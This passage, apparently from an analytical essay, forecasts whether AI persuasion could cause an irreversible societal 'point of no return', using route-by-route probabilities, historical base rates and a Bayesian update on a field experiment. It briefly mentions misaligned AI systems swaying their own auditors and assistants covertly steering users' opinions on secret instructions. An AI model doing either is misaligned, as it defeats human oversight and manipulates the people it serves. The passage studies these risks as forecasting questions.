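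On the remaining route, an AI system persuades a few decision-makers without changing average opinion. The persuasion would not need to last long if they made an irreversible decision, such as allowing a company to publish a dangerous model for anyone to copy.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) offers some evidence that AI can affect an expert's decisions indirectly. In a month-long field experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a large public hospital in China, researchers gave patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The doctors' decisions shifted in the direction of the chatbot's advice. The doctors may simply have been accommodating their patients' requests, which is a normal part of medicine. Officials also hear from people who have consulted AI, but they usually have more advisers than doctors do and more time to check what they are told.

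Hackenburg and colleagues mention that misaligned AI systems could sway the people responsible for auditing them. Their experiments measured the average effect on volunteers who were strangers to the persuader, which is weak evidence about whether AI could get a particular official to make a particular decision.

This risk can depend heavily on how a government makes decisions. If an AI adviser has a 30% chance of misleading any one official, a decision made by one official goes wrong 30% of the time. If the decision needs a majority of five officials, and each consults a different adviser with independent errors, it goes wrong 16% of the time. If all five use the same adviser, and it misleads either all of them or none, the chance is 30% again. A forecaster can learn more about this route from finding out which AI advisers the officials use than from another survey of the public.

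Suppose a forecaster puts the three routes at 0.5% for mass opinion, 1% for entrenched ideologies and 2% for decision-makers. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.995 × 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 3.5%.

If the first two could happen only when the decision-makers had also been persuaded, the total would be 2%. The true figure is probably in between, because an entrenched movement could more easily get its own people into office.

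### Have earlier media caused one?

Karnofsky objected that the reasoning behind a persuasion-driven point of no return would also have predicted such events from radio, television and the internet. Either those predictions would have been wrong, or societies have already been through several points of no return. In both cases, he argued, it is unclear why AI deserves special attention.

Kokotajlo called this a "good argument" and answered by ranking the changes by their prior chance of transforming how ideas spread. He guessed that the internet and big data ranked highest, followed by language models for propaganda and censorship, then radio and television, and finally the changing business models of the media, but he was not sure of the order. He added that he was not predicting anything unprecedented, because societies' ability to recognise and handle new problems had collapsed before,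 notably under totalitarian governments. He concluded only that people should do more research on forecasting the effects of persuasion tools.

Kokotajlo's older precedents, the printing press before Europe's religious wars and radio before totalitarian rule, are hard to interpret. Britain and the United States also had mass radio in the 1930s and remained democracies, so radio alone was not enough to cause totalitarian rule. Printing spread religious propaganda, but also scientific results and the arguments against them. Rulers who broke with Rome also had political and financial reasons.

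Whether these cases count as points of no return depends on which group we consider, as it does with AI. Opponents of the Nazi regime inside Germany lost almost all their power to change its course, but the rest of the world could still stop it, and foreign armies ended it after twelve years. The papacy never won back most of Scandinavia, so the Reformation was arguably a point of no return for the Catholic Church there, though few people today would call it a catastrophe for humanity.

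Any historical base rate is unreliable because it depends on which cases the forecaster counts. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple method, estimates the chance of an event in the next case as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of times it has happened in n cases. Counting the printing press, radio, television and the internet as four cases with no point of no return gives 1/6, or 17%. If the Reformation and Nazi Germany both count as points of no return, the estimate is 50%. Counting twenty new media, none of which caused one, gives about 5%. Four cases are too few to support a low estimate, even if none of them caused a point of no return.

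Barnes had the impression that people who worried in the past about a decline in public reasoning had usually been wrong, and therefore wanted unusually strong evidence before accepting that AI persuasion was a significant problem. Barnes also argued that evolution should have left people fairly resistant to manipulation by strangers, since our ancestors gained from persuading others and lost from being fooled. That argument is more reassuring about short chats with an AI than about an AI companion that someone has trusted for years.

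A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay raised a different objection, that persuasion would mostly speed up changes that were likely anyway. The commenter argued that in any conflict, at least one side benefits from pushing people towards values they already find attractive, so those values tend to spread no matter who has the best persuasion tools. On this view, a persuader who wanted humanity to devote itself to making paperclips would be at a great disadvantage.

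Kokotajlo agreed about the paperclips but replied that technology might change faster than ideas could adapt to it, and that attractive values need not be good. Many false beliefs are attractive too, although reality corrects some of them. He also thought that ideologies whose followers controlled the technology platforms would have a large advantage. The commenter accepted that changes in values might be irreversible, because people who held the new values would not want to go back. The objection therefore rules out the strangest outcomes but still leaves open a lasting commitment to a familiar ideology.

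Kokotajlo and Karnofsky also disagreed about how much a moderate improvement in persuasion would matter. In a comment on *Risks from AI persuasion*, Kokotajlo described a world without impressive chatbots, in which AI made censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubled the effect of propaganda by 2026. For example, if each weekly hour of partisan content used to move people 2 percentile points along the ideological spectrum, it would now move them 4. He considered that world "really dangerous". Karnofsky guessed that persuaders gain a lot when they first learn to understand their audience and much less from further effort, and that doubling their effectiveness therefore should not be very frightening.

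Experiments with human persuaders partly support Karnofsky. Even after many hours of preparation and coaching, elite debaters were only about twice as persuasive as untrained laypeople. AI was then much more persuasive than the debaters because it supplied more information, so a new method can bring further gains after returns to an old one diminish. Nobody has comparably tested either side's view of the social consequences, because the harm from censorship and the effect of propaganda haven't been measured consistently over time.

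### Updating on the field experiment

Evidence should change a forecast by an amount that depends on how surprising it would be under each hypothesis. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that everyday persuasion is strong, meaning that secret instructions to a popular assistant could shift average opinion by at least 0.2 SD in two months. A large field experiment then finds an effect of less than 0.1 SD. The forecaster thinks such a result had a probability of 0.1 if everyday persuasion is strong, since the researchers might have chosen an unsuitable topic, and 0.8 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

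(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.03 / 0.59 ≈ 5%.

The experiment by Velez and colleagues produced a result of this kind. Its effect of 0.034 SD was just distinguishable from zero on a one-sided test, but for this calculation it only matters that the effect was far below 0.2 SD.

The 30%, 0.1 and 0.8 are all invented, and the answer is sensitive to the 0.1. The forecaster might instead hypothesize that a company could achieve a strong effect by training its model to persuade and letting it raise politics more often. The experiment is a poorer test of this hypothesis, because its assistant had no such training and was deliberately restrained. The chance of a small result might then be 0.4 even if the hypothesis is true, in which case the probability falls only from 30% to 18%. Eight weeks with a new assistant barely tests the hypothesis that a companion could strongly influence people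 over several years. If the chance of a small result under that hypothesis is 0.7, the probability falls only to 27%.

The researchers expect even smaller effects on a more polarised issue, which could justify a larger update, but two other considerations justify a smaller one. Covert persuasion seemed to work better on people who had used the platform most before the persuasion began, although most of the differences between subgroups could have been due to chance. If this difference is real, it might matter for assistants that people use for years. Velez and colleagues also suggest that an assistant drawing on biased sources might have a larger effect than one that adds its own arguments.

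The cautious forecaster then has to put the update back into the chain. Suppose they think that persuasion has a 60% chance of overcoming a society's defences if everyday persuasion is strong and a 3% chance if it isn't. Before the experiment, the chance for that step is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.03, or about 0.2, as in the table. Afterwards it is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 0.06, and the estimate for the mass-opinion route drops from 0.5% to about 0.16%. A forecaster who had read the experiment before choosing 0.2 should not make this adjustment, which would count the same evidence twice.

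The experiment is much less relevant to the other two routes. It did not measure whether people leave an ideology, and its participants were ordinary voters, not ministers or auditors. If the forecaster keeps those routes at 1% and 2%, the combined estimate falls only from 3.5% to 3.1%.
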